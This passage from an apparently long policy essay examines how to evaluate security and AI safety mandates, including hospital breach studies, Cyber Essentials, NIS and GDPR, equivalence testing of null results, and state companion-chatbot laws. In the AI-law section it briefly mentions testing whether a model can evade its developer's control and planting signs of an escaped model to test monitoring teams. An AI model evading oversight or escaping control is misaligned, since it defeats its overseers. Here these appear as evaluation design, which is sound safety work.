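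Angst and colleagues used data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Since nobody had measured how seriously each hospital took security, they used a statistical model to group hospitals by how their chance of a breach changed over time. Two groups fitted the data. One contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit, religious or non-academic, or that belonged to small hospital chains. The researchers labelled the hospitals in this group symbolic adopters.

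Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, but it eventually reduced them among the hospitals labelled as real adopters. An evaluator who pooled all the hospitals, or stopped after a year, could conclude that the technology was useless.

The study's labels are its weak point because no one visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the systems they had bought. Nominal adoption would explain why a group's breaches stayed high despite its security spending, but a shortage of technical staff would also explain it. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since the study uses hospitals' breach records to form the groups and then uses the groups to explain why security did not prevent breaches. The study mainly provides evidence about the kind of hospital that benefits from security technology. It does not test whether a law can get nominal adopters to use the technology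 in practice, although Angst and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospitals facing active inspections adopted quality programmes more fully.

Kwon and Johnson, in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, compared security investments that hospitals made before they had a breach with those made in response to one. The sample was 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013). They related a hospital's investments to how long it went without a security failure, using a survival model, which medical researchers use to relate a treatment to how long patients live.

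Investing in security before a breach was associated with fewer failures than investing after one, and it was more cost-effective. But hospitals that invest early may simply be better run. Those that invest after a breach were already vulnerable, and one new system may not fix all their weaknesses.

Kwon and Johnson also found that outside pressure, such as regulation, weakened the benefit of proactive investment. This finding is closer to a test of mandates, but it has two possible explanations. Hospitals may put less thought into spending that a law forces on them, so a mandate would achieve less than the voluntary results suggest. Or hospitals that wait for a law may be worse at security in general, and the same spending could still have helped them a good deal. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to follow hospitals that a new law forced to invest and compare them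 with similar hospitals in a state without the law.

Requiring safeguards may help the organisations with the weakest security. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, from a company that sells security services, describes another study by the same pair. It found that complying with federal rules improved the protection of patient data among the worst hospitals, while organisations that kept a security plan up to date got far more from their spending. If a mandate mostly helps firms that were doing badly, an average over all firms will understate its effect on them. Evaluators should therefore record how good each firm's security was before the mandate and report results for the weakest firms separately.

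### Cyber Essentials and the detection problem

Cyber Essentials, which began in 2014, is a British government-backed certificate for organisations that use five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. It is voluntary for most organisations, but some government contracts require it. In a 2023 survey, 35 percent of certified organisations gave this requirement as their main reason for first getting the certificate.

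The controls do well in technical tests. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites a study in which the controls dealt with 99 percent of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69 percent of the 137 weaknesses found and partly dealt with another 29 percent. These studies assume that a firm applies the controls properly, and they do not show how many attacks real firms avoid.

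The consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. They decided not to measure successful attacks, because attacks on any one organisation may be rare and victims may not want to disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls improved their protection. But when asked how far they would have used each control without the certificate, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. Taken at face value, these scores mean the scheme changed very little.

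The consultants warn that organisations may overestimate what they would have done. One large business told them that certification had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines at the end of their supported life. An evaluator could check such a claim against the company's equipment records, which would be better evidence than a confidence score.

The comparison group also has problems. In a separate 2023 survey, a fifth of British businesses said they used all five controls, far more than held the certificate. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Process Evaluation* had warned that an impact study would need to find out which uncertified organisations already used the controls. The consultants could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones, and only about 6 percent of the uncertified organisations they telephoned took part.

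A higher rate of reported attacks among certified organisations does not necessarily mean that the scheme does harm. In earlier research that the consultants cite, 50 percent of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, against 24 percent of organisations that had never held the certificate. Certified organisations may attract more attacks, but they may also be better at noticing them. One large organisation said it had seen more incidents since certification but that fewer were getting through.

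Invented numbers show how large this effect can be.

| Illustrative year | Weak security | Better security |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attacks | 40 | 20 |
| Share of successful attacks that the firm notices | 25% | 80% |
| Successful attacks on record | 10 | 16 |

A firm with better security may suffer fewer successful attacks but record more of them, because it detects a larger share. Suppose one firm suffers 40 successful attacks and records 10, while a firm with better security suffers 20 and records 16. An evaluator can correct for this by having testers secretly carry out 20 harmless break-ins at each firm. If the first firm notices 5 and the second notices 16, their detection rates are 25 and 80 percent. Dividing each firm's recorded attacks by its detection rate gives the true figures, 40 and 20. This works only if the staged break-ins are about as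 hard to notice as real ones.

Incidents can also cause adoption. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) tracks the same medium and large businesses and large charities over several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to have improved their use of the five controls by the next interview, while those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. A one-time survey would find the controls concentrated among past victims, which could make it look as if the controls cause incidents. Between interviews, 31 percent of organisations took up at least one main security standard and 20 percent lapsed, so a single check of adoption soon goes out of date.

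Insurance claims are a more promising outcome, because they record losses that an insurer has reason to verify. DSIT's consultants report that certified organisations make 80 percent fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024) gives the figure as 92 percent and presents it as proof that the scheme works.

The gap in insurance claims between organisations with and without Cyber Essentials certification is large enough that the controls may well explain part of it. It isn't proof, since more careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Certification also comes with insurance for some organisations at no extra cost. If the comparison includes them, some may make fewer claims because they forget they have a policy they didn't seek out. Comparing claims from the same organisations before and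 after certification would be a much better test, especially for organisations that got certified only to keep a government contract. The contract rule works as a mandate for those organisations, and the existing studies don't measure its effect.

### A mandate without a baseline

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, in force since 10 May 2018, require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, to take appropriate security measures and report serious incidents. They also cover some online services. The law requires the government to review whether the rules work. The first review, in 2020, found it was too early to judge the longer-term benefits, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

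The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022) reports a survey sent to all 605 regulated organisations, of which 82 responded. Of the 68 respondents that were operators of essential services, 28 percent said they had introduced new security policies because of the rules, and another 51 percent said they had strengthened existing ones. Board-level support for security had risen at 71 percent. Of all the operators the rules cover, 61 (14 percent) confirmed that they had put plans in place to fix weaknesses.

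The officials concluded that the rules were largely working, but they could not say whether the rules had reduced incidents. They had no count from before 2018 because nobody could require firms to report to a central body then. They also could not estimate what would have happened without the rules. Reported incidents fell from 13 in 2019 to 12 in 2020, a change that could easily be due to chance, and some of those incidents may not have been cyber incidents. The officials noted that a fall could mean that firms were detecting fewer incidents.

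The count was also far too narrow, because organisations in the same sectors informally told the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, about many more incidents than they officially reported. The rules also changed how much organisations reported. Some may have kept quiet for fear of a fine, but 45 percent of the surveyed operators said they had become more willing to tell their regulator about incidents too small to require a report.

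The survey is better evidence that practice changed, though it has gaps too. Only 14 percent of the regulated organisations answered, and those with good results to report may have been more likely to do so. The officials compared the 79 percent of operators that had introduced or strengthened policies with the 33 percent of British businesses that had a formal policy on cyber risk. We can learn little about the rules from that comparison, because nearly all the operators were large organisations, the wider survey covers businesses of every size, and the two percentages measure different things.

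About 85 percent of operators said they had already improved their security before 2018, when the NIS rules took effect, and 78 percent named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a reason for improvements. Regulators thought that progress would have continued without the NIS rules, but much more slowly. If they were right, the benefit of the rules is the harm prevented between when the improvements were made and when they would have been made anyway. For example, if a rule leads a firm to make an upgrade two years earlier, and the upgrade prevents one power cut a year, the rule prevents two power cuts. An evaluator who assumed that the firm would never have upgraded would credit the rule with preventing ten power cuts over a decade.

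*Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), an opinion from Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, rated the review fit for purpose, so a review can apparently meet the official standard without estimating harm. The officials proposed collecting yearly figures on incidents, independent audits, improvement plans and enforcement notices for the next review, due in 2027. Those figures would show a trend but would not supply the missing baseline.

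### Mandates that allow a comparison

Some American firms were exposed to the GDPR, which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, and others were not. In *Regulating data*, Motoki and Pinto (2025) compared the two groups. Exposed firms lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value, relative to unexposed firms, in the week enforcement began. According to the University of East Anglia, Motoki and Pinto also examined how investors reacted to 62 data breaches. After the GDPR, a breach at an exposed firm was associated with a fall of up to 5.3 percent in its share price over five days, compared with firms outside the regulation.

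These results test the mandate rather than a safeguard, and they cannot separate the effects of the GDPR's security duties from those of its notification duties and large fines. The share price reactions suggest that the law made breaches more expensive for firms, which gives managers a reason to prevent them. They do not show that breaches became less common, and 62 is a small sample for comparing exposed and unexposed firms before and after a law.

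Hiring is a more direct sign of changed practice than a published security policy, because a firm can publish a policy in an afternoon but has to pay a security team every month. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) examined how firms' hiring of cybersecurity staff related to two changes in the enforcement of British data protection law. Measuring hiring could still miss firms that train their existing staff or pay an outside contractor.

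American states adopted data security laws for insurers at different times, which allows comparisons between states. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafted a model law for states to adopt. According to Kocsis (2021), *Two More States Adopt NAIC Model Data Security Law*, it requires insurers to have a written security programme, train staff, supervise suppliers and certify their compliance every year. South Carolina was the first state to adopt a version, the blogger Dissent (2018) reported in *South Carolina Enacts First Insurance Data Security Act*. Its law took effect on 1 January 2019 and gave insurers until 1 July to set up their programmes. Maine followed in January 2022 and North Dakota that August.

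A researcher could compare insurers in states that adopted the model law early with insurers in states that adopted it late, though no published study of its effect on breaches seems to exist yet. The law also requires insurers to report breaches to the state, so recorded breaches would probably rise. Measuring the age of insurers' web server software instead would avoid that problem. Murciano-Goroff recovered this information for other firms from archived web pages. The researcher would also have to exclude national insurers, which may apply one state's rules everywhere, and read each state's version of the law, because states have often changed the model to make compliance easier, as Vorbrich (2023) notes in *Ensuring Insurer Security*.

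### What to record under an AI safety law

The same mistakes can occur with AI safety frameworks, tests and audits. A developer can publish a framework without changing its practices, just as a hospital can buy encryption software and then keep the password with the laptop. An evaluator should therefore record what a developer has documented separately from what it actually does.

| Requirement | Shows that the document exists | Would show that practice changed |
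|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published text | Release decisions in which a limit in the framework applied, and what the developer did |
| Safety testing | A published summary of results | Whether testing finished before the release decision, and what the developer changed because of it |
| Protection of model weights | A written security policy | How many staff can copy the weights, and how many staged thefts succeed |
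| Independent audit | A signed report | Problems the auditor found, and the share fixed by the next audit |

The entries in the last column are still only intermediate outcomes. Someone other than the developer also needs to check them, for example through random inspections, because a company can fill in a log without carrying out the safeguard, just as it can write a framework without following it.

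Selection is likely to be as serious a problem for AI as it was for hospitals. The developers that published frameworks before any law required it may also have had larger safety teams or more dangerous models. Comparing their incidents with those of other developers would mostly measure these differences between companies rather than the effect of the frameworks. It is better to follow the same developer over time and concentrate on safeguards it did not use before the law. If it already tested whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, the law did not cause those tests, but it may have led to a new test of whether the model can evade its developer's control.

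Because better monitoring will also raise the number of incidents that developers report, regulators could record whether the developer noticed each one first or, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the victim did. If developers' reports double while the share they discovered themselves rises from a third to nine-tenths, better detection probably explains much of the increase. If that share stays the same, a real rise in incidents is more likely. For a firmer answer, testers could plant signs of an escaped model in a developer's systems without telling the monitoring team, then record how many the team finds and how long it takes.

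## Reading a null result

A null result is an estimate that cannot be distinguished from zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that either there may be no meaningful difference to find, or the study's data may be too limited or too variable to detect one. An evaluator who gets a null result therefore needs to ask which effects it rules out.

Coverage of a study on breach notification laws shows how a null result can be misread. In 2008 Romanosky and colleagues circulated a draft reporting no statistically significant evidence that the laws reduced identity theft. According to the blog post *Please read more carefully*, the trade publication Bank Technology News ran the headline "Study: Data Breach Laws Don't Reduce ID Theft". *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by the security writer Schneier, said the same draft showed an average reduction of 2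 percent.

With two more years of data, the estimate became a statistically significant fall of 5.7 percent. That doesn't prove the laws worked, but the headline was wrong even before the new data, because an estimated fall of 2 percent that might be due to chance is compatible with both no effect and a larger fall.

### Which effects the interval leaves open

Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant fall in breaches and described their results as "precisely estimated nulls". Readers can use the standard errors to check how precise the estimates are.

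The coefficient for the number of breaches is −0.039, with a standard error of 0.117. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.269 to 0.190. These are logarithms, so we raise *e* (about 2.718) to each power, which gives 0.76 and 1.21. The laws could have done anything from cutting recorded breaches by 24 percent to raising them by 21 percent.

| Outcome | Coefficient (standard error) | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
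|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | −0.039 (0.117) | 4% fewer | 24% fewer to 21% more |
| Records exposed | 0.147 (0.699) | 16% more | 71% fewer to 356% more |
| Identity theft complaints, 2005–2019 | −0.031 (0.028) | 3% fewer | 8% fewer to 2% more |

The result for breaches does not rule out a reduction of one fifth, which would be a great success for a law. The result for records exposed rules out almost nothing. Only the interval for identity theft is narrow, and it includes the earlier estimate of a 5.7 percent fall.

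Vaaler and Greenwood also estimate the change in the number of complaints separately for each year after a law, and these estimates cast more doubt on their view that the early fall did not last. Complaints were 9 percent lower after one year, 22 percent lower after four and 30 percent lower after ten. Only the estimates for the first five years are statistically significant, but the later ones lost significance because the standard error grew from 0.046 to 0.280, while the estimated fall got larger.

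The 30 percent figure isn't trustworthy either. Complaints were about 24 percent higher two years before a law than around the time it took effect, so they may already have been falling. Still, the estimate grew while becoming less certain, which is poor evidence that the effect faded.

### How small an effect counts as none

If someone has specified the range of effects too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, a study can show that an effect falls within it. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero.

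An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the true effect is at least as large as the margin, and calls it negligible only if the data rule out effects that large in both directions. A common version checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The figure is 90 rather than 95 because the test allows a 5 percent error on each side. One advantage, as Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) point out in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, is that a small, noisy study has trouble passing an equivalence test, even though it can easily fail to find a difference.

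Vaaler and Greenwood set their margin at 36 percent of the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies across states and years. For the logarithm of records exposed, the standard deviation is 4.83, so the margin is 1.74. A coefficient of −1.74 means an 82 percent fall in records exposed, so a law that cut the number by 80 percent would count as having no meaningful effect.

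The 36 percent figure comes from Hartman and Hidalgo, who recommend it for a different purpose, checking whether two groups were similar before a policy began, for example in age or income. They offer it only as a default, and say that knowledge of the subject is a better basis for a margin. The figure suits state breach data especially badly because the standard deviation includes the permanent differences between states like California and Wyoming. The more the states differ, the larger an effect can be and still count as negligible.

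For the number of breaches, Vaaler and Greenwood compare the coefficient of −0.039 with the margin of 6.75 breaches a year. They describe the coefficient as a change in absolute counts, but their method, Poisson regression, gives a change in the logarithm of the expected count, so the units don't match. On the log scale, a coefficient of −6.75 would mean a 99.9 percent drop in the expected count, so almost any estimate would fall within the margin.

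The margin would still be too wide if both numbers were in the same units. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list held a little over 9,000 breaches when the study used it, and the study's data cover 765 combinations of state and year, an average of about 12 breaches each. With a margin of 6.75, preventing more than half of those breaches would count as no meaningful effect.

They also seem in several places to compare the margin with the estimate alone rather than with its interval. One estimate concerns records exposed by internal causes, such as employee error, under laws that let individuals sue. It is 1.68, just inside the margin of 1.74. They write that all the tests in that group "easily pass", but this estimate has a standard error of 1.02, so its 90 percent interval reaches about 3.4, nearly twice the margin.

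Hartman and Hidalgo recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data would support, which lets readers avoid arguing about which margin to use. Based on the published standard errors, that margin is a fall of roughly 21 percent for breaches, 73 percent for records exposed and 7 percent for identity theft. Anyone who calls these null results precise has to argue that falls of that size would not matter.

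A more useful margin is based on the smallest effect worth having. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises choosing the margin in advance, and *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) describes this as the generally accepted rule. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always find one that supports the conclusion they want.

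Romanosky and colleagues estimate the savings from breach laws using an average of $6,383 stolen per theft and 238,791 reported thefts a year. On those figures, each 1 percent fall in thefts is worth about $15 million a year. If the laws cost firms, say, $30 million a year, a 2 percent fall would cover the cost, so showing that the laws failed would require ruling out falls of 2 percent or more. The interval for 2005 to 2019 extends to a fall of 8 percent, so it does not rule them out.

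Economists often claim to have found no effect when their estimates can't rule out a meaningful one. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates failed even lenient equivalence tests.

### The case for a precise null

Vaaler and Greenwood have better arguments than the margin. One is that their method can detect an effect of a breach law, because it reproduced the earlier fall in identity theft for 2005 to 2010. That is a useful check, but the standard error was 0.021 in that analysis and more than five times as large for breaches. An effect that stood out in the complaints data could easily be missed in the breach data.

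They also found null results in almost every subset of breaches they examined, even though they chose not to make the usual correction for running many tests, which made significant results more likely. The null results in the subsets strengthen the main finding, but by less than the number of tests suggests, because the tests reuse overlapping parts of the same data. If random variation obscured an effect in the full list of breaches, it probably obscured it in many of the subsets too.

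The estimate for records exposed is positive, but with a standard error of 0.699, its sign is only weak evidence that any effect the study failed to detect was an increase rather than a fall. If the laws had cut exposed records by a fifth, the estimate would still be positive about 37 percent of the time by chance.

In their most elaborate check, a randomisation test, they assigned laws at random, estimated the effect of these imaginary laws, and repeated this 1,000 times. For breaches, the random estimates average −0.107 with a standard deviation of 0.277, so the real estimate of −0.039 looks typical of chance.

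This shows that chance could explain the result, but not that the true effect is small. An estimate of −0.27, or 24 percent fewer breaches, would also have fallen within one standard deviation of the random average. The formal test seems to compare the real estimate with the average of the random ones. If so, running more simulations would make the test look more decisive without adding any data.

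The random estimates also raise doubts about the standard errors. For breaches, their standard deviation is 0.277, more than twice the reported standard error of 0.117. If 0.277 were used as the standard error, the interval would run from 44 percent fewer breaches to 65 percent more. For records exposed, the standard deviation is 0.342, about half the reported standard error of 0.699. Even with the smaller figure, the interval would run from 41 percent fewer records to 126 percent more.

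### What a study could have detected

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find with a stated probability, here 80 percent. It is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. For 80 percent of estimates to pass that point, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

Romanosky and colleagues' estimate had a standard error of 0.020, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.056, or about 5.6 percent. Their study was only just large enough to reliably detect the 5.7 percent effect they estimated. For Vaaler and Greenwood, the minimum detectable fall was about 28 percent for breaches, 86 percent for records exposed and 7.5 percent for identity theft over the full period. If breach laws had reduced breaches by 5.7 percent, Vaaler and Greenwood's study would have produced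 a null result about 92 times in 100.

The 2008 blog post's author wrote that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and a reader replied in the comments that it absolutely is. The reader was right in principle, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the study was to detect an effect if there was one.

Suppose an official thinks a law is equally likely to do nothing or to cut harm by 5.7 percent, and a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting that cut gives a null result. Such a study gives a null result 95 percent of the time if the law does nothing and 20 percent of the time if it works, so the probability that the law works falls from 50 percent to 17 percent. If the study had only an 8 percent chance of detecting the cut, as with the breach counts, the probability would fall only to 49 percent.

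Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge part of this problem near the end of their article. Their calculations suggest that the analysis of breach counts would benefit from a sample 2.6 to 5.5 times as large, and they advise caution about concluding that the laws don't reduce breaches. Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, 5.5 times the data would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 28 percent to about 13 percent. Detecting a fall of 5.7 percent would take around 30 times the data, and there are only fifty states to collect it from. Measuring a less noisy outcome would help more than adding years of breach counts.

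An evaluator of an AI law can do a similar calculation before collecting any data. Suppose a regulator records 50 serious incidents in the year before a law and would expect another 50 the next year without it. If the counts vary only by chance, the standard error of the change is about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and the minimum detectable effect is a fall of about 43 percent. A comparison group would add its own random variation, which would make the minimum detectable effect larger.

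### Dilution

An outcome can also include a lot of harm that the law could not have prevented. Schneier gave this as one reason the 2008 estimate was so small. He wrote that most identity theft starts with a victim's own home or work computer rather than a large company database. A law that greatly reduces one part of a total may barely change the total, which is called dilution.

How much this matters depends on the share of identity theft that starts with firms. Besides the 12 percent from the FTC's telephone survey and the 26.5 percent from Secret Service cases, Romanosky and colleagues cite 35 percent from a Javelin Research survey.

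| Share of identity theft that starts with firms | Fall in the total if a law prevents 10% of that share | Fall in that share implied by a 5.7% fall in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.2% | 48% |
| 26.5% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 35% | 3.5% | 16% |

The middle column shows why a null result for total identity theft is weak evidence against a breach law. Preventing a tenth of the thefts that start with firms would be worthwhile, but under all three figures it would reduce total identity theft by less than the 5.6 percent that Romanosky and colleagues could reliably detect.

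The 48 percent fall in the last column is hard to believe, but the 12 percent figure behind it is probably too low, because 56 percent of the victims in that survey didn't know the cause. Among the 44 percent who did, the share was 27 percent (12/44), close to the Secret Service figure.

Romanosky and colleagues argue that dilution does not bias their estimate. They write total identity theft as *Y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, where *y*₁ is theft caused by breaches and *y*₂ is all other identity theft. If the law changes only *y*₁, *Y* changes by the same amount, and including *y*₂ only makes the estimate noisier.

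The argument is correct for numbers of cases but not for percentages. Suppose a state has 1,000 identity thefts a year, of which 265 start with firms, and a law prevents 57 of those 265. Both numbers fall by 57, but that is a 5.7 percent drop in all identity thefts and a 22 percent drop in those that start with firms. The argument therefore does not apply to the main estimate, which is a percentage.

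Their other version of the equation, which uses complaints per 100,000 people, does fit the argument. It gives 1.36 fewer complaints in each half-year, with an interval from 2.8 fewer to 0.1 more, which just includes zero. If 26.5 percent of the average of 32 complaints come from thefts that start with firms, that is a fall of about 16 percent in those thefts.

Both versions assume that a breach law leaves other identity theft unchanged, which may not be true. Someone who freezes their credit after a breach letter is also protected from a thief who opens accounts with details from a stolen wallet. If the law prevents some of these other thefts, it can affect more than the firms' share, and the percentages in the last column are too high.

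### Other reasons for a null

Noise and dilution are only two of the ways an effective law can produce a null. Each explanation calls for a different check.

| Explanation | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Firms and consumers do what they would have done anyway | See whether the interval excludes every effect worth having and whether intermediate outcomes also stayed the same |
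| Non-compliance | Firms ignore the law | Inspect a random sample of the firms it covers |
| Spillover | The comparison group improves too | Study only firms with local customers; test whether later laws have smaller effects |
| Dilution | Most of the measured harm has causes the law does not address | Count only the harm it could prevent |
| Noise | Chance variation hides the effect | Calculate the minimum detectable effect |
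| Reporting offsets prevention | Fewer incidents happen, but people report a larger share | Use records from someone the law does not bind, or estimate unreported incidents from overlapping lists |

If a rule had no measured effect because firms didn't comply, that result is weak evidence about whether the rule would work if they did. The remedy may be to enforce the rule rather than replace it. Breach laws could have this problem, since Nieuwesteeg found that firms notified people very rarely even after the laws raised the number of notices. New York City's law on automated hiring tools could have it too.

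Vaaler and Greenwood doubt that spillover across state lines, which they call "bleeding", explains their results. They note that identity theft fell in the short term as each state adopted its law, and argue that spillover would be unlikely to hide a change in breaches without also hiding one in identity theft.

But spillover between states could hide a fall in breaches while leaving most of the fall in identity theft visible. Breaches fall only if firms improve their security, and a national firm is likely to do that for all its customers at once, including those in states without the law. Identity theft may fall because residents who receive notices protect themselves, and a state's law mainly changes the notices its own residents receive.

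They also consider whether, in states that began publishing breach notices, more reporting could have cancelled out a real fall in breaches. They call this highly unlikely because the two changes would have to match precisely, but their interval is so wide that a rough match is enough. If a law cut breaches by 20 percent, the share that reached the Clearinghouse's list could have risen by up to about 50 percent and the net change would still be inside the interval. Their analysis of health care breaches, which uses data largely from federal records, answers this objection better.

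Several explanations can apply at once. A law might prevent a tenth of breaches among the firms that comply, while half the firms ignore it and reporting rises a little. No single explanation would then account for the whole null result. An evaluator who has ruled out only one or two of these explanations should describe the law's effect as unknown and report the confidence interval.

### One significant result among many

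A single significant result can mislead as badly as a null result. If a law has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant.

In one set of 57 estimates from Vaaler and Greenwood, for example, only one is statistically significant, fewer than the three or so that chance would produce. Taken literally, it means that four years before a state let individuals sue over breaches, the number of exposed records was more than 99 percent lower than around the time the law took effect. The estimate is more than 3.5 standard errors from zero, but the law cannot have caused a difference that came before it. Vaaler and Greenwood also write that no estimate in the set exceeds their margin of 1.74, but this one is more than three times that size.

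In another analysis, they found 19 percent more fraud complaints after breach notification laws, and this estimate was also more than two standard errors from zero. The other seven estimates in the same table were not significant. Someone who saw only the 19 percent figure might conclude that the laws cause fraud.

The positive result from Romanosky and colleagues deserves the same scrutiny. Only one of their four main estimates was clearly distinguishable from zero. They then tested whether the effect depended on time since adoption, urbanisation, income, the strictness of the law and how many other states had one. In less urban states the fall was about 1 percent and not significant, while in more urban states it was about 9 percentage points larger.

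The urban result is 3.4 standard errors from zero, so running five or six tests does not easily explain it. A government survey had also found more identity theft in urban areas, which was a reason to test for an effect there. But the paper's discussion section reports no significant effect in regions with higher populations, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The urban difference is not a sound basis for policy until it appears again in other data, and the complaints from 2010 onwards would be a natural place to check.

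Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect. Suppose the true fall in identity theft was 3 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Only estimates of a fall of at least 3.9 percent would be significant, and about a third of studies would produce one. Those studies would overstate the fall by 30 percent or more, and the rest would report a null.

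## Natural experiments that AI laws offer

In a natural experiment, a rule applies to some people or firms but not to similar others, without anyone having designed this as a study. Breach notification laws created one because they spread unevenly, and AI laws are now creating others. How useful these are depends mostly on whether companies change their products only where a law requires it.

### One model everywhere, or a different product in each state

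A frontier developer trains a model once and usually releases it in all fifty states. If California's SB 53 leads to better safeguards, Texans get them on the same day as Californians, and a comparison of the two states will show no effect even if the law works well. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers only a handful of developers, so data from fifty states would still describe the decisions of only those few companies.

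Companies don't always extend a local rule to everyone. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter found that after the GDPR, the privacy policies of American online services generally did not give Americans the terms they gave Europeans. But training a second frontier model for one state would cost far more than writing a second privacy policy.

State comparisons have a reasonable chance of working for chatbot laws because a company can leave its model alone and add an age check or a suicide hotline message only for users in certain states. An evaluator can check this by opening identical accounts in, say, Washington and Montana and holding the same scripted conversations from each before and after Washington's law takes effect. If the chatbot changes only in Washington, the comparison is sound. If it changes in both states, the company has probably applied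 the rule nationally, and comparing harm in the two states would miss the benefit.

### Companion chatbots

The best natural experiment at present is the spread of state laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require the bot to disclose that it is an AI and its provider to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds that the laws share a basic structure, so an evaluator can pool them as versions of one policy.

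The number of suicides is a poor measure of whether a chatbot law works, even though preventing them is a main aim. Suppose a state has 100 suicides among young people a year, chatbots contribute to 4 of them, and a law prevents half of those. Deaths would fall from 100 to 98, but chance typically moves the total by about 10. A better early measure is the share of scripted conversations about suicide in which the bot refers the user to a crisis line. Researchers could then survey young users about whether they saw a referral and whether they contacted anyone.

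California will also produce official data. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, operators must report yearly from 1 July 2027 on how often their safety protocols were triggered. These reports will be hard to use because they start eighteen months after the law's main duties, which leaves no baseline, and New York requires no reports to compare them with. More referrals under the protocols could also mean more users in distress, more users altogether or better detection.

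Differences between the laws help evaluators test particular provisions. New York and Rhode Island, unlike the other ten states, have no extra protections for minors, such as limits on emotional manipulation. Researchers could open accounts with adult and teenage birth dates in states with and without these protections, and record how often the bot discourages the user from seeking help elsewhere.

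| Illustrative share of test conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a rule for minors: teenage accounts | 30% | 12% | −18 |
| State with a rule for minors: adult accounts | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| State without one: teenage accounts | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| State without one: adult accounts | 30% | 24% | −6 |

In the state with the rule, the share falls by 12 points more for teenagers than for adults. In the other state, it falls by 1 point less for teenagers than for adults. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference, a fall of 13 points. Economists call this a triple difference. It removes changes that affect everyone in a state and changes that affect teenagers everywhere, such as a new teen mode that a company introduces nationwide. If the company also extends changes it made because of the rule to teenagers in other states, the estimate leaves out that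 part of the rule's effect.

The laws also cover different products. In Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, they cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others require something like a continuing relationship with the user. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws*, notes that Oregon defines a companion chatbot by its behaviour, which is narrower than the definition by capability in California and Washington. An evaluator must therefore record whether the law applies to each bot in each state. Products outside the laws make a poor comparison group because companies have lobbied over which products the laws cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

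Other pressures on chatbot companies are growing at the same time. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes lawsuits as already having an effect. A company that adds safeguards because a family has sued it will probably add them in every state, so comparing states would cancel out the effect. A new rule in one state is a bigger problem. New York will soon require social media platforms to show mental health warnings (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*). If teenagers' mental health then improves in New York, surveys alone could not show which law was responsible. Test conversations with chatbots would avoid this problem.

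Tests can also measure how companies respond to narrower duties. Colorado's law restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as lawyers or members of certain other professions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) introduces a benchmark, built from judicial opinions, that can detect changes over time in how chatbots handle legal questions. Running it from accounts in Colorado and a neighbouring state, before and after the law takes effect, would show whether companies had changed their bots for Colorado alone. Evaluators need to collect the "before" results soon, and by 31 December 2026 for Oregon and Washington.

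### Sexual deepfakes

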